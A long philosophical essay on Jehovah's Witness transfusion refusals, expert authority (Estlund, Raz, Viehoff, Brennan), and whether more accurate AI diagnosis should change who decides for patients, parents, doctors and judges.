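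*Ethical issues in the forced transfusion of Jehovah's Witness children* (1996) reviews the usual justifications for overriding the parents' refusal and calls them "seriously problematic". In *Secular Clinical Ethicists Should Not Be Neutral Toward All Religious Beliefs*, Brummett argues that appeals to best interests, harm and an open future all fail because they try to justify the override without taking a position on whether the religious belief is true.

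Liberals often reply that the judge isn't taking sides on religion, because she relies on goods that people need for almost any kind of life, such as health, a working body and freedom from severe pain. A Witness needs them too, for example to preach from door to door. The judge can therefore give a reason that does not come from a rival faith, but this doesn't show that she is neutral about the mother's belief, because no decent judge would order the transfusion if she were sure that it would deprive the baby of eternal life. Clayton's argument about the state implies that she should ignore religious truths even if she knew them, but in this case that would mean knowingly doing a child the worst harm there is.

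A different reply is that the parents' sincerity is not evidence that they are right. Clayton points out that even someone who thinks parents may do whatever is best for their child must mean what really is best for her, or what the evidence suggests is best. Parents can't make something good for a child just by believing that it is. The mother therefore has to give the judge some reason to think she is right, beyond the strength of her conviction.

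That also weakens the argument from infinite loss. Another family could believe that God condemns any child who dies because her parents refused medicine. The judge would then have an infinite loss on each side and no evidence to choose between them. If the judge had to accept every such claim, she would also have to let Christian Science parents withhold insulin from a diabetic child, as long as they feared for the child's soul. So she has a good practical reason to decide on the medical evidence. This reply shows that courts could protect hardly any child if an unsupported claim about the afterlife were enough to stop them, but it doesn't prove the mother wrong.

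Philosophers have also argued about these cases using a thought experiment from the American philosopher John Rawls. He asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own religion or position in it. One argument is that they would put freedom of conscience above almost everything else and make parents the protectors of their children, so Witness parents should decide. The reply is that they would know they might turn out to be the child. They would want the freedom to choose their own religion, and they would hardly agree to die as infants for their parents' beliefs. The reply is more convincing, but it assumes that they would fear an early death more than the chance that the parents are right about God.

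The Witnesses' own teaching may offer a way to avoid the conflict. The 1961 warning was about parents who break God's law themselves. Parents who refuse consent and lose in court have not done that, and an infant can't consent to anything. *Pushing the Boundaries* (2012), written by clinicians for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, says that asking a family to choose between sin and their child's death seems impossible, and that the clinicians usually don't expect a family to make that choice. If only a person who consents is guilty, a court order can save the child's life without anyone losing salvation. Judge Wright understood Jessie Jones to accept similar reasoning at her bedside, but Jones later argued in court that the transfusion had violated her conscience, and some parents may feel the same about their child's. A judge who relied on this argument would also be interpreting religious doctrine,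 which secular courts try to avoid.

The September 2026 rule change makes the parents' claim harder to defend for the main blood components. It would be strange for the Governing Body to leave the decision to each member's conscience if a wrong choice deprived a child of eternal life. A baby has no conscience about blood yet, so her parents would be following their own. But this argument does not apply to whole blood, which the leaders still forbid, or to a mother who reads Acts for herself and thinks the leaders now allow too much.

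Brummett concludes that secular ethics needs some commitments about what the world is like, and that seems right in this case. A judge who orders blood for an infant can't claim to have no view on whether the transfusion will ruin the child's eternal life, because she is acting as though it won't. She has good grounds for doing so, since nobody has given her evidence that it will, and the doctors have given her strong evidence that the baby will die without it.

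Even if courts may act as though the belief is false when a baby needs blood, they don't do the same to an adult Witness, because her right to refuse never depended on the belief being true. Bernice Brooks could have been completely wrong about what God wanted, and the decision about her own body would still have been hers. When parents refuse blood for a baby, who has not chosen their religion, letting her die for it could be justified only if it would be good for her, and that depends on whether their belief is true.

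## Does knowing better give anyone a right to be obeyed?

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone has authority merely because they know better. His reply to anyone who makes this inference is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise. It usually makes sense to follow good medical advice, but the doctor has no right to act on it until the patient agrees.

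Estlund's main subject is politics. Since ancient Greece, critics of democracy have compared governing to medicine. Nobody would let a crowd vote on a life-or-death medical decision, so why let one vote on wars and taxes? The comparison seems to favor epistocracy, which is rule by those who know best. Estlund divides the case for epistocracy into three claims, which he calls tenets:

- Truth: political decisions can be right or wrong by a standard that does not depend on how people made them.
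- Knowledge: a fairly small number of people know that standard better than everyone else.
- Authority: their knowledge justifies giving them political authority over everyone else.

He accepts the first two and rejects the third, because it commits the expert/boss fallacy.

Estlund also has a more ambitious reason for rejecting the third tenet. He thinks a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including many mistaken ones but not crazy or vicious ones. Even if the pope knew exactly what God wanted, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine would not justify coercing them. The political philosopher Daniel Viehoff (2016) points out in *Authority and Expertise* that critics doubt anyone can separate the reasonable views from the rest in a principled way. Estlund (2011) concedes in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*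 that he has not proved the requirement and calls it a "provisional leap". But the expert/boss fallacy is a fallacy even if he is wrong about the requirement, because anyone who infers authority from knowledge must still justify that step.

### Raz's missing step

The most influential answer is the service conception, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). On this view, authorities exist to serve the people who obey them, and one person has authority over another only if two conditions hold. First, the other person must conform better to the reasons she already has by following the authority's directives than by deciding without them. Second, getting the decision right must be more important than making it herself.

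When both conditions hold, Raz thinks the directive should replace the person's own weighing of the reasons, not be added to it as one more consideration. Suppose a doctor gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no treatment decisions right, a patient gets 70 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 34 of the decisions, and the doctor is right on 27 of those. If the patient always follows the doctor, she gets 90 right. If she backs her own view in half of the disagreements, with no way to tell which ones the doctor got wrong, she gets only 80 right.

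*Against Deference to Authority* accepts much of Raz's account but prefers habits of obedience to this kind of replacement. A patient with such a habit would take prescribed tablets without much thought, but could still stop to think when her doctor proposed something that mattered deeply to her.

For an adult Witness, whether her hematologist meets Raz's first condition depends on the question. If she asks which drug will raise her hemoglobin fastest, she will do better by following the hematologist. Whether she should accept red cells depends, for Raz, on the reasons that really apply to her, which may differ from the ones she believes in. If God forbids transfusion, obeying the hematologist would lead her wrong. If God doesn't, obeying might well serve her better than following her own judgment, but medical training doesn't help anyone find out whether God forbids it.

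An atheist who accepts Raz's theory could therefore think that the hematologist meets the first condition even on the question of blood. The second condition would then have to protect the patient's choice. It plausibly does, since some decisions, such as the romantic choices Viehoff mentions, are valuable partly because the person makes them herself. Even if a matchmaker had an excellent record of predicting happy marriages, nobody would have a duty to marry the person she picked. Deciding whether to risk death for one's faith seems at least as personal.

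But Raz's second condition doesn't tell us which decisions are like this, so someone who thinks survival matters more than self-direction can accept the whole theory and still conclude that the Witness ought to obey. The law also protects refusals that have nothing to do with deep convictions. An English court would uphold a competent patient's refusal of blood even if she gave no reason. To explain this, a follower of Raz could say that decisions about one's own body always matter enough, whatever the reason behind them.

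Another option is to argue that even if a patient has a duty to obey her doctor, it does not follow that anyone may force treatment on her. A diabetic may do wrong by ignoring his doctor's instructions about insulin, but the doctor would still commit battery by injecting him against his will.

### Advice that sounds like an order

Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher, thinks Raz's first condition confuses good advice with authority. The political philosopher Fabienne Peter sets out his objection in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (2019). Suppose a financial expert knows exactly how you should save for retirement. You would do well to follow her instructions, and perhaps even better to treat them as orders. If you spend the money on a boat, you have been foolish, but you have not disobeyed anyone. In Darwall's view, authority requires the standing to hold someone accountable,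 and her expertise doesn't give her that.

Raz conceded in reply that an instruction has no authority when the only thing in its favor is that it expresses an expert's view of what is good to do. He said expertise matters to authority when it combines with something else, such as a need for people to coordinate.

Peter explains the difference with an idea from the philosopher David Enoch. A friend who mentions that it is your grandmother's birthday points out a reason to call her that you already had. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing does more, because drivers already had a reason to stop if someone crossed, and her step makes that reason apply now. Similarly, drivers already needed to choose the same side of the road, and an official who tells everyone to drive on the right settles which side it is.

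During an operation the staff have to act together, so when the surgeon tells a nurse to clamp a vessel, the nurse has a duty to do it and answers to the surgeon if he doesn't. The same surgeon may tell a patient on the ward that she must have blood, but that is advice, however firmly the surgeon puts it, because she doesn't need to coordinate with anyone about what goes into her veins. A health officer's quarantine order is closer to the surgeon's order to the nurse, since an infected person endangers others and isolation works only if enough people comply. The Ontario judges who ruled for Georgette Malette made a similar distinction when they accepted compulsory treatment for contagious disease.

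### Finding the expert

In Viehoff's example, a passenger has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself, so he tells another passenger what to do. She already has a duty to help if she can do so without much risk or trouble, and following the doctor is the best way to carry it out, so she ought to do what he says because he says it. The doctor's expertise does create a duty to obey, but only because she already has a duty to help. If the sick man had validly refused resuscitation, nobody would have a duty to follow the doctor's instructions, even though the doctor would be just as skilled.

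Viehoff argues more broadly that an expert's authority has to make up for the weaknesses of the person who obeys. It can't do that if that person is no better at recognizing the expert than at answering the original question. Suppose a man judging alone is right 60 percent of the time, a good adviser 90 percent, and a quack 30 percent. If he picks the good adviser over the quack 80 percent of the time, obeying whichever one he picks makes him right 78 percent of the time. If he picks the good adviser only 40 percent of the time, obeying makes him right 54 percent of the time, which is worse than judging alone.

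Patients can usually check a doctor's expertise. They can find out where she trained, how her patients fared and how often they sued her, and they can judge those results without knowing how to practise medicine. Viehoff argues that moral expertise is different, because people can check someone's moral record only by using the same moral judgment they needed help with. People with different values will therefore pick different experts.

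Religious expertise raises the same difficulty. A Witness and a Catholic who agree on the best hematologist in the city may still disagree about who can tell them what God wants, because each relies on beliefs the other rejects. The hematologist's authority, if she has any, is therefore limited to the medical question.

Someone can also benefit from obeying an expert without knowing why the expert should be obeyed. A small child obeys her mother because she is her mother, without comparing her mother's judgment with her own. This works fairly well as long as mothers generally know better than small children. Viehoff warns that adults may keep obeying leaders who no longer know better, since leaders enjoy their position and followers who don't know what justified it can't notice when the justification has gone. A Witness who refuses whole blood simply because the Governing Body says so is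 obeying in this way, and she depends on the Governing Body to correct the rule if it is a mistake.

### When a refusal is void

Consent given at gunpoint doesn't count. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) asks why a refusal should always count, even when refusing is wrong. He imagines a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured after a crash and tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe refuses. If authority always required consent, Joe would escape hers by behaving despicably, which Estlund finds absurd. He concludes that the refusal is void because it is wrong, so Joe has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed. He calls this normative consent.

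The duty to obey holds even when the person in charge makes some mistakes. If the flight attendant sends Joe for bandages and he correctly thinks that water is more urgent, he should normally fetch the bandages anyway. The duty also applies to a passenger who was never asked to agree to it, because refusing would not have removed the duty.

Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, offers a simpler explanation. Joe has to help the injured, and following the flight attendant is often the most efficient way to do it, but he doesn't have to accept her authority. Maring (2022), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, also argues that normative consent and similar theories fail. The bandage example is the best evidence for Estlund's view, because Joe apparently has to obey an order that isn't the best way to help. Hall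 could answer that arguing takes time, so the duty to help explains most of what Joe ought to do even in that case.

Estlund thinks that only some wrongful refusals are void. If you have often borrowed a friend's car and now refuse to lend him yours for no good reason, you treat him badly, but he still has no right to take it. A wrongful refusal of sex is also fully effective. But if your roommate never lets you play the stereo, after a while you may play it without her permission. Estlund admits that he has no general test, but suggests that the difference may be whether ignoring the refusal would let others interfere with someone's body or property.

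On this account, even if Bernice Brooks wronged her family by refusing blood, her refusal would still have forbidden a transfusion, because a transfusion would have interfered with her body. Estlund notes that people normally think a basically sane person can block sex and other invasive acts by refusing, whatever her reasons.

Parents who refuse blood for a baby are closer to the roommate than to someone protecting their own body or property. The roommate has a real say that others should respect, but she loses it on a particular matter if she abuses it. If it is wrong of the parents to let the baby die, their refusal may be void, and the doctor may proceed as if they had said yes.

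This extension goes beyond what Estlund claims. He developed the idea to explain duties to obey, and he stresses that a void refusal of authority does not permit anyone to do anything. But his stereo example already involves a void refusal that permits an action. The extension also has the advantage of allowing the transfusion without giving the doctor authority over the family. A mother who consents to her son's tonsil operation has not agreed to obey the surgeon in other matters, and the same is true if the law treats her as having consented to a transfusion.

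This account still needs something like the harm threshold, because a refusal that is only slightly wrong should not be void. It also needs someone other than the doctor to decide whether the parents have crossed that threshold. Otherwise, a doctor who wanted to treat a child could remove the parents' objection by declaring it wrong.

### Why the judge decides and the doctor testifies

Viehoff distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. One is that we should obey certain people because they are experts. The other is that we should give experts the offices whose authority comes from somewhere else. For example, if the law gives the holder of an office the power to settle some question, only the person who holds the office has that power, even if a more capable candidate was passed over.

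At the hearing for Baby AB in Dublin, the head of intensive care knew far more than Judge Gerard Hogan about a three-month-old's lungs and hemoglobin, but he had no power to override the parents. Hogan had that power because he was a High Court judge, and any other High Court judge who took the call that night would have had it too. The specialist testified under oath, and Hogan could question his evidence and accept or reject it.

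Such an order can bind people even if it turns out to be mistaken. Estlund explains this using juries. When a properly run trial ends in an acquittal, nobody may privately punish the defendant, even someone who knows that he is guilty. The verdict has this force partly because trials tend to get things right, through evidence, cross-examination and discussion. If courts decided guilt by tossing a coin, it is hard to see why anyone should respect the result. But once the procedure is good enough, even its mistaken verdicts bind people.

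Even if Baby AB would have survived without blood, the parents would still have had to allow the transfusion. Expertise supports the court's authority indirectly. The judge doesn't need to be a medical expert, but a court that ignored medical evidence would soon lose its right to be obeyed.

Viehoff sees no reason to think that experts are entitled to hold the office, since a society could honor them just as well with a prize or a framed note of congratulations. He does think that we have some reason to choose more reliable people for offices. A panel of doctors could test a specialist's opinion better than a judge can. But the doctors would have no special skill in deciding how much weight a family's religion deserves, and parents might suspect them of siding with their colleagues. A judge with an independent medical adviser would get most of the benefit of a panel.

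### Are voters like parents?

Voters do not decide only for themselves, and some philosophers have concluded that they have no more right than parents to decide badly. The argument can go step by step:

1. A competent adult may refuse blood, however foolishly, because the decision is about her own body.
2. Parents who refuse blood for a baby are deciding for someone else, so they can't rely on that right.
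3. A court may therefore overrule them when their decision would do the child serious harm.
4. Voters also decide for others, because the laws they support bind people who voted the other way, as well as children who can't vote.
5. Some voters are so ignorant or unreasonable that their decisions expose others to serious harm.
6. The state may therefore overrule those voters or take away their votes.

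The fourth premise is true and important. A man who votes for a war after five minutes' thought can't say that he is risking only his own life. Mill insisted in *On Liberty* that adults may make their own mistakes, yet he also proposed extra votes for educated people. He saw no inconsistency in this because he thought of voting as power over others.

The American philosopher Jason Brennan gives the argument its best-known modern form in *Against Democracy* (2016). He agrees with Estlund about experts. In an earlier paper, quoted by Econlib (2011), he says that a nutritionist may not force him to follow a diet even if she knows it would be good for him. An extract from the book, published on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, uses his sister-in-law, a dietitian, as the example. Brennan replaces Estlund's authority tenet with an "anti-authority tenet", under which it is justified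 to deny citizens political authority over others if they are morally unreasonable, ignorant or incompetent about politics.

The two tenets are easy to confuse, but Brennan's does not involve the expert/boss fallacy, because it concerns who should lose power and does not require that anyone else deserve to gain it. Similarly, the court took one decision away from Baby AB's parents because of what their choice would have done to their son, and nobody had to show that doctors have a right to rule families.

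Brennan compares voters to jurors. A defendant has a right to a fair trial, so if the jurors ignored the evidence or didn't understand it, he can object to the conviction without claiming that he would make a better juror. Brennan argues that citizens have a similar right to competent government. According to a Cato Institute review, he proposes that people should have to prove some minimum of knowledge before they vote, as physicians must before they practice medicine.

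### Citizens are not wards

The baby in a transfusion case can't speak for himself, so an adult has to decide for him. Most of the people voters affect, by contrast, are adults with their own opinions and votes. They haven't been placed in anyone's care, and they can argue with their fellow voters, organize against them and defeat them at the next election.

Overruling a parent also differs from removing a voter. When Hogan overruled Baby AB's parents, the blood went to their son, not to them. A citizen who loses her vote must still obey the laws, which other people now make without her. If an exam removed 30 of every 100 voters, 36 of the remaining 70 would be a majority and could make laws for all 100. The anti-authority tenet supports only the claim that the 30 should not rule. We would still need a reason why the 36 should, and "they passed the exam" is very close to the claim about experts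 that Brennan rejects.

Brennan replies that no one has a fundamental right to a share of political power. One vote among millions gives a person almost no control over the laws, so taking it away deprives her of very little, and she remains free to run her own life. That is fair, but it also means that taking away one ignorant person's vote hardly protects the rest of us. Exclusion makes a difference only when it removes many people, who can then lose a great deal as a group, particularly if they are mostly poor or belong to the same minority.

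Estlund raises a version of this worry against Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Educated people as a group differ from others in race, sex and religion, and a designer could adjust the extra votes to correct for those differences. But a reasonable person could still suspect that the educated share some other, unnoticed bias. Estlund argues that this suspicion is enough to defeat a justification for ruling people because it is reasonable, even if not everyone should share it.

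Contrary to Estlund, Hall thinks a system that excluded only people who are clearly ignorant about politics would pass Estlund's own test. It may always be controversial who the experts are, but nobody could reasonably deny that these people are ignorant. This is the strongest version of the proposal, because it requires agreement only about the worst cases. But somebody still has to write the questions and set the pass mark. Officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting, and a reasonable person who knows that history can object to the examiners even if she doesn't doubt that the worst-informed voters are ignorant.

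### No court above the voters

Parents and doctors who disagree can go to a court that both sides already recognize. Viehoff notes that state institutions supervise parents to some extent, while politics normally has no third party who can step in. Examiners in politics would belong to the same political community as the people they tested and would have a stake in who passed.

Brennan answers that every democracy already has to decide who may vote. Democracies exclude children, largely because of doubts about their competence, and somebody had to choose the age. He has also suggested letting ordinary citizens choose the standard of competence. People may be able to say what a well-informed voter would know even if they don't know it, much as they can describe a good doctor without being one. An exam based on their standard would be more acceptable than one that professors or politicians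 wrote. But an age limit applies to everyone and everyone outgrows it, whereas an adult who keeps failing an exam could be without a vote for life.

Constitutional courts are the nearest thing most countries have to a court above the voters. They resemble a court in a transfusion case more than an exam for voters does, because they usually examine a particular law and don't measure the competence of the people who voted for the government. Judges don't test parents either, so even if Baby AB's parents had known almost nothing about child health, the court would have left them alone until one of their decisions endangered him. Estlund points out that parents do rather badly when pollsters ask them about important matters in raising children. Hardly anyone infers that they can't make good decisions for their children, so he thinks we should be slow to draw the same conclusion about voters who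 fail political quizzes.

If voters are like parents, that supports a power to strike down a disastrous law more than it supports taking away votes in advance. Brennan could reply that juries are the better model, because a defendant can object to an incompetent jury even if it reaches the right verdict. But he would then be giving up the comparison with parents, because a court looks at what the parents' choice will do to the child. If they make a safe choice for a silly reason, the court leaves them alone.

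### How much do political experts know?

A doctor can tell a judge that a baby will probably die within hours, that red cells will probably save him and that nothing else will work. Few political decisions come with evidence like that. When economists disagree about a tax, the results may take years to appear, and the economists may still argue about what caused them. The fifth premise therefore needs more support than surveys showing that many voters know little.

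It also needs support because a group can decide better than its members. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about majorities choosing between two options. If 10,000 people vote independently and each has a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has a 49 percent chance, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time. Estlund, who defends democracy, thinks we can't assume that voters do better than chance, because people in a racist or sexist society may share the same errors. For the theorem to settle the matter in Brennan's favor, he would have to show that voters on the whole do worse than chance.

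Brennan says that we should judge democracy by its results, and that they are not good enough. He can point to foolish wars and harmful economic policies that had popular support. These can kill far more people than one family's refusal of blood, so a lot can be at stake even though obvious emergencies are rare. But he can't point to a modern country that has tried a competence exam and done better. His proposal is experimental, unlike the transfusions given over parents' objections, which have a known record.

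Peter disagrees with Darwall's view that expertise is the wrong basis for authority altogether. She argues that people can be to blame for ignoring what they ought to believe about how to act, so a directive can be legitimate if real expertise exists and the directive gives people a reason to act on it now. But she thinks political questions soon tend to go beyond anyone's expertise. Abortion, climate policy and social services all involve facts that are hard to establish and values that people reasonably dispute. When nobody can show who is right, citizens can still agree on a procedure or an arbitrator and hold one another to the result.

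By Peter's standard, a baby who needs blood is an unusually good case for relying on experts, since the forecast is reliable and nearly everyone outside the family agrees that the baby should live. An epidemic can be nearly as good a case. Viehoff imagines a country whose citizens have already democratically made it a duty to limit the spread of infection. If obeying the government's chief scientist is the best way to fulfill that duty, the scientist may have real authority over them about how to limit infection. Whether to close the schools for another month is a different kind of question, because it also depends on how much education, income and company people should give up for a lower risk, and an epidemiologist has no special knowledge of that.

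## Would it matter if the better judge were an AI?

In the cases so far, doctors were the best at predicting who would survive. In several recent studies, however, AI systems diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians did. If an AI also became the best judge of who will die without blood, that would matter less to an adult patient deciding about her own body than to the parents, doctors and judges deciding about someone else's.

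### How AI compares with doctors

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a test of an OpenAI model on real emergency records from Beth Israel, a Boston hospital. Researchers compared the model's diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission with those of two experienced physicians. The model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of cases and the physicians in 55 percent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The test covered 76 patients, according to Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial*, so the gap was about nine people. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) notes that the researchers did not clean up the records beforehand and did not think AI was ready to practice medicine alone.

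The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* covers two systems that also plan treatment. MIRA, from TU Dresden, Heidelberg University and other institutions, works in a simulated hospital, where it questions patients, orders tests and writes prescriptions. A second AI played each patient, answering only from a real emergency record. Google's AMIE manages patients over several visits. Google compared it with 21 primary care physicians, using actors who described symptoms by text chat.

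Microsoft's diagnostic system selects questions and tests step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 highly unusual cases.

| System | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | Diagnosis, 76 real emergency patients | 67% | 55% |
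| MIRA | Diagnosis, 311 simulated emergency cases | 87.8% | 78.1% (specialists), 71.1% (mixed team) |
| AMIE | Appropriate plan at first visit, 100 acted cases | 95% | 72% |
| Microsoft's system | Diagnosis, over 300 unusual cases | More than twice the physicians' accuracy | |

Some of these comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage. When Microsoft tested its system on 56 difficult cases, the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, according to Medical Economics. The doctors compared with MIRA worked in German emergency departments, but the records came from an American database, which may also have been in the training data of the models behind MIRA. But newer models have since overtaken the ones MIRA and AMIE ran on, so the gap may well be wider now.

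The evidence is weaker on choosing a treatment. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) says doctors are still better at weighing the options. AMIE's score suggests otherwise, but it partly measures how closely a plan followed British guidelines. The Decoder mentions no test of transfusion decisions in either study, and the database behind MIRA's cases covers only adults. MIRA's 98.6 percent score on appendicitis is therefore very indirect evidence of how well it would judge whether a bleeding baby needs a transfusion.

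None of these scores gave an AI system power over any patient. Utah gave an AI some in a 2026 pilot, which lets it handle some prescriptions and extends its authority in stages. A good record may persuade the state to extend that authority further, but the power to prescribe still comes from the state, much as Judge Hogan's power over Baby AB's treatment came from his office.

### The patient who says no

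A more accurate system could give an adult Witness a better estimate of her own danger. Carson's figures put a severely anemic patient's risk of death at roughly one in three, but an AI that took account of her heart, her age and how fast she is bleeding might put her own risk at 10 percent or at 60. A 60 percent risk would give her good reason to reconsider if she is refusing because she thinks bloodless surgery will be enough. If she is refusing because she believes God forbids transfusion, she would know more precisely how likely she is to die if she obeys.

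An AI's better judgment shouldn't change who decides. The Ontario judges accepted that Georgette Malette's doctor was right about the medicine and still held that he had committed battery. Their reasoning did not depend on how much better his judgment was than hers, so it should apply equally to an AI's judgment. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* similarly says that British patients may refuse treatment because they distrust AI guidance, since they may refuse for any reason.

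AI raises the newer question of whether a patient can insist that only humans diagnose her. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed such a right in 2020. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they say its best justification is political, because it lets citizens act on their worries about AI's place in society, provided that those worries are rational and meet the standards of public debate.

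That condition is stricter than the law on transfusion, which protects a refusal made for a bad reason or for none. Critics have replied that it would require hospitals to judge each patient's ideology or religion, and that autonomy and pluralism give the right a better basis. But autonomy may not support so broad a right either. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) argues that patients have strong claims over what happens to their bodies and their medical information, but less clear claims over the tools a doctor uses to think. Under this view, a patient could usually keep her data from an outside company, but the hospital would not always have to run a separate service without AI.

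This seems right, and it fits the principle that protects Witnesses. Unlike a transfusion, a calculation about a patient's blood count puts nothing into her veins. But the law is unsettled. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* finds no explicit right in EU law to avoid automated medical decisions.

A right to refuse AI would also mean little if no doctor could do the work as well without it. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues more generally that refusal is meaningful only when there is a reasonable alternative. Witnesses know this problem from hospitals that offer no surgery without blood.

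Ploug and Holm now doubt that a right to refuse AI protects patients well. A patient who opts out loses the benefits of AI and does nothing to correct its mistakes, and fewer people will opt out as the benefits grow. Ploug and Holm therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which could come from an independent AI.

For a Witness, the more immediate danger is that staff will treat an AI's recommendation as the default. Parejo-Guzmán and Cobos-Sanchiz (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Management of Religious Diversity in Healthcare*, warn that a system may recommend blood for a Witness because nobody programmed it to recognize her objection. That is a reason to record her refusal where both the software and the staff will find it.

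### A forecast as evidence against parents

Suppose a hospital tells a judge that, according to its AI, a baby has a 90 percent chance of dying without red cells. The way courts treat doctors' evidence suggests that the judge could probably hear this forecast, but through a doctor who testifies under oath, as one did in Baby AB's case. Software can't take an oath or face consequences for careless testimony, so a doctor would have to adopt the forecast as her own and defend it.

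The judge should also ask whether such forecasts are accurate. If the system gives a group of children a 90 percent chance of dying without a transfusion, about nine in ten of those who go without one should die. A high score for diagnosis doesn't show that the forecasts meet this test. This is unusually hard to check because doctors transfuse almost every child in that position. A system trained on hospital records would lack the same evidence that doctors lack, but it could still produce a precise-looking number.

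AI could also help parents who reach an emergency hearing with no medical expert of their own. A second system could read the child's record within minutes and show, for example, that the child was stable and could safely wait. Ploug and Holm note that human second opinions are available only when treatment isn't urgent, and they think AI might provide second opinions in emergencies too.

The second system would need to be independent of the first. If two systems are each wrong in 10 percent of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1 percent. If they were trained on the same records and make the same mistakes, both will be wrong in 10 percent, and the judge will learn nothing new from their agreement.

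It is also unclear who would be responsible for a mistaken forecast. Temsah and colleagues name the clinician, the vendor and the institution as candidates, and describe the legal and ethical frameworks as underdeveloped. Parejo-Guzmán and Cobos-Sanchiz add that responsibility is harder to assign when nobody can trace how a system reached its result. A family shouldn't have to work this out before it can complain. The simplest arrangement would be to hold the hospital that relied on the forecast responsible to the family, and leave the hospital to recover its losses from the vendor.

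### Must doctors and judges defer?

Doctors and judges can't claim the patient's right to make her own mistakes, because they are deciding for someone else. This suggests an argument that no court seems to have adopted, though it follows naturally from how courts treat parents. Courts overrule parents whose choice would seriously harm a child. Suppose an AI had clearly outperformed doctors at deciding which bleeding children need red cells. A doctor who withheld blood on a hunch, against the system's advice, would expose the child to the same danger as parents who refuse it, and her medical license would give her no more right to do so than parenthood gives them.

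Some evidence suggests that patients do worse when doctors are free to overrule AI. The medical reference service epocrates describes an analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Collaboration improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. In one comparison, GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it scored 76 percent. Experts were the most reluctant to follow algorithms. But in a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, the doctor and the AI each made an assessment, the AI then set out where they disagreed, and the clinicians ended up about as accurate as the AI alone. Their accuracy rose from 75 percent to 82 or 85 percent, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first.

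One objection is that somebody has to be accountable. Jakob Kather, whose group helped develop MIRA, compared such systems to an aircraft's autopilot and said that ultimate responsibility will always remain with physicians. *Preventive governance* adds that a doctor must be able to understand a decision, step in and reverse it, not just be present. But a doctor can be accountable without being free to follow every hunch. She is already accountable for acting on laboratory results she could not have produced herself. In those cases, her job is to use a reliable laboratory, make sure the sample came from the right patient and notice when a result makes no sense.

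Another objection is that nobody can see why the system reached its answer. This matters less for a doctor than for a judge. A doctor can check the system's record, and doctors often use drugs that work for reasons they don't fully understand. In court, parents can dispute the claim that their son's bleeding won't stop, but they have little way to challenge a bare figure of 93 percent. A court that has to give the parents reasons should therefore want the medical facts behind the figure.

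Unusual cases are the most serious difficulty, especially when records are missing, as they are for severe anemia without transfusion. Rarity alone isn't a reason to distrust AI, since Microsoft's system did well on unusual cases. MIRA was right about 98.6 percent of appendicitis cases but only 72.4 percent of pneumonia cases, so a doctor needs to know how a system performs on the condition she is treating.

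A doctor who has information the AI system lacks, such as that the bleeding has just stopped, should act on it. If she merely disagrees, and the system has a better record on cases like this one, she should normally follow its advice or get another opinion if there is time. She owes this to the child, not to the system or the company that sells it. So far, this duty is only moral. Parents have to obey a judge because the law gives the judge that power, but Utah's pilot gives an AI no comparable power over doctors. Temsah and colleagues warn that a doctor who works without a tool her colleagues use may be offering a different standard of care and risking liability. Courts might therefore come to expect doctors to consult a system well before they expect them to follow its advice.

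For a judge, the duty covers only the forecast. If an AI could have predicted exactly how well Ricky Green's spinal surgery would go, the Pennsylvania judges would still have had to decide whether the chance to stand justified overruling his mother.

### If the system also knows what she wants

The Witness's values are the one subject her doctor could hardly claim to know better than she does. An AI that predicted those values better than anyone else would therefore seem to threaten her right to decide more than an AI that made better diagnoses.

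The best-developed proposal, for patients who can no longer decide, comes from *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). Relatives often guess wrongly what a patient would want, so the paper proposes further training a language model on material about or by the patient, such as medical records, questionnaires and, with permission, emails. Relatives could then use the model to predict what she would choose. Its use would be voluntary, and it would normally help the relatives decide, not replace them. An earlier proposal, by the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler, was to predict her wishes from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background.

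The personal version might be needed for a Witness, because nearly everyone else of her age and sex would accept blood. But *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (Starke and Jox, 2024) warns that the model may fall back on the most common view in its original training data while imitating the patient's way of speaking. Her old emails could also mislead the model. If she wrote in 2019 that she would never take red cells, she may only have been repeating the rule that applied until September 2026, when the Governing Body left red cells to each member's conscience.

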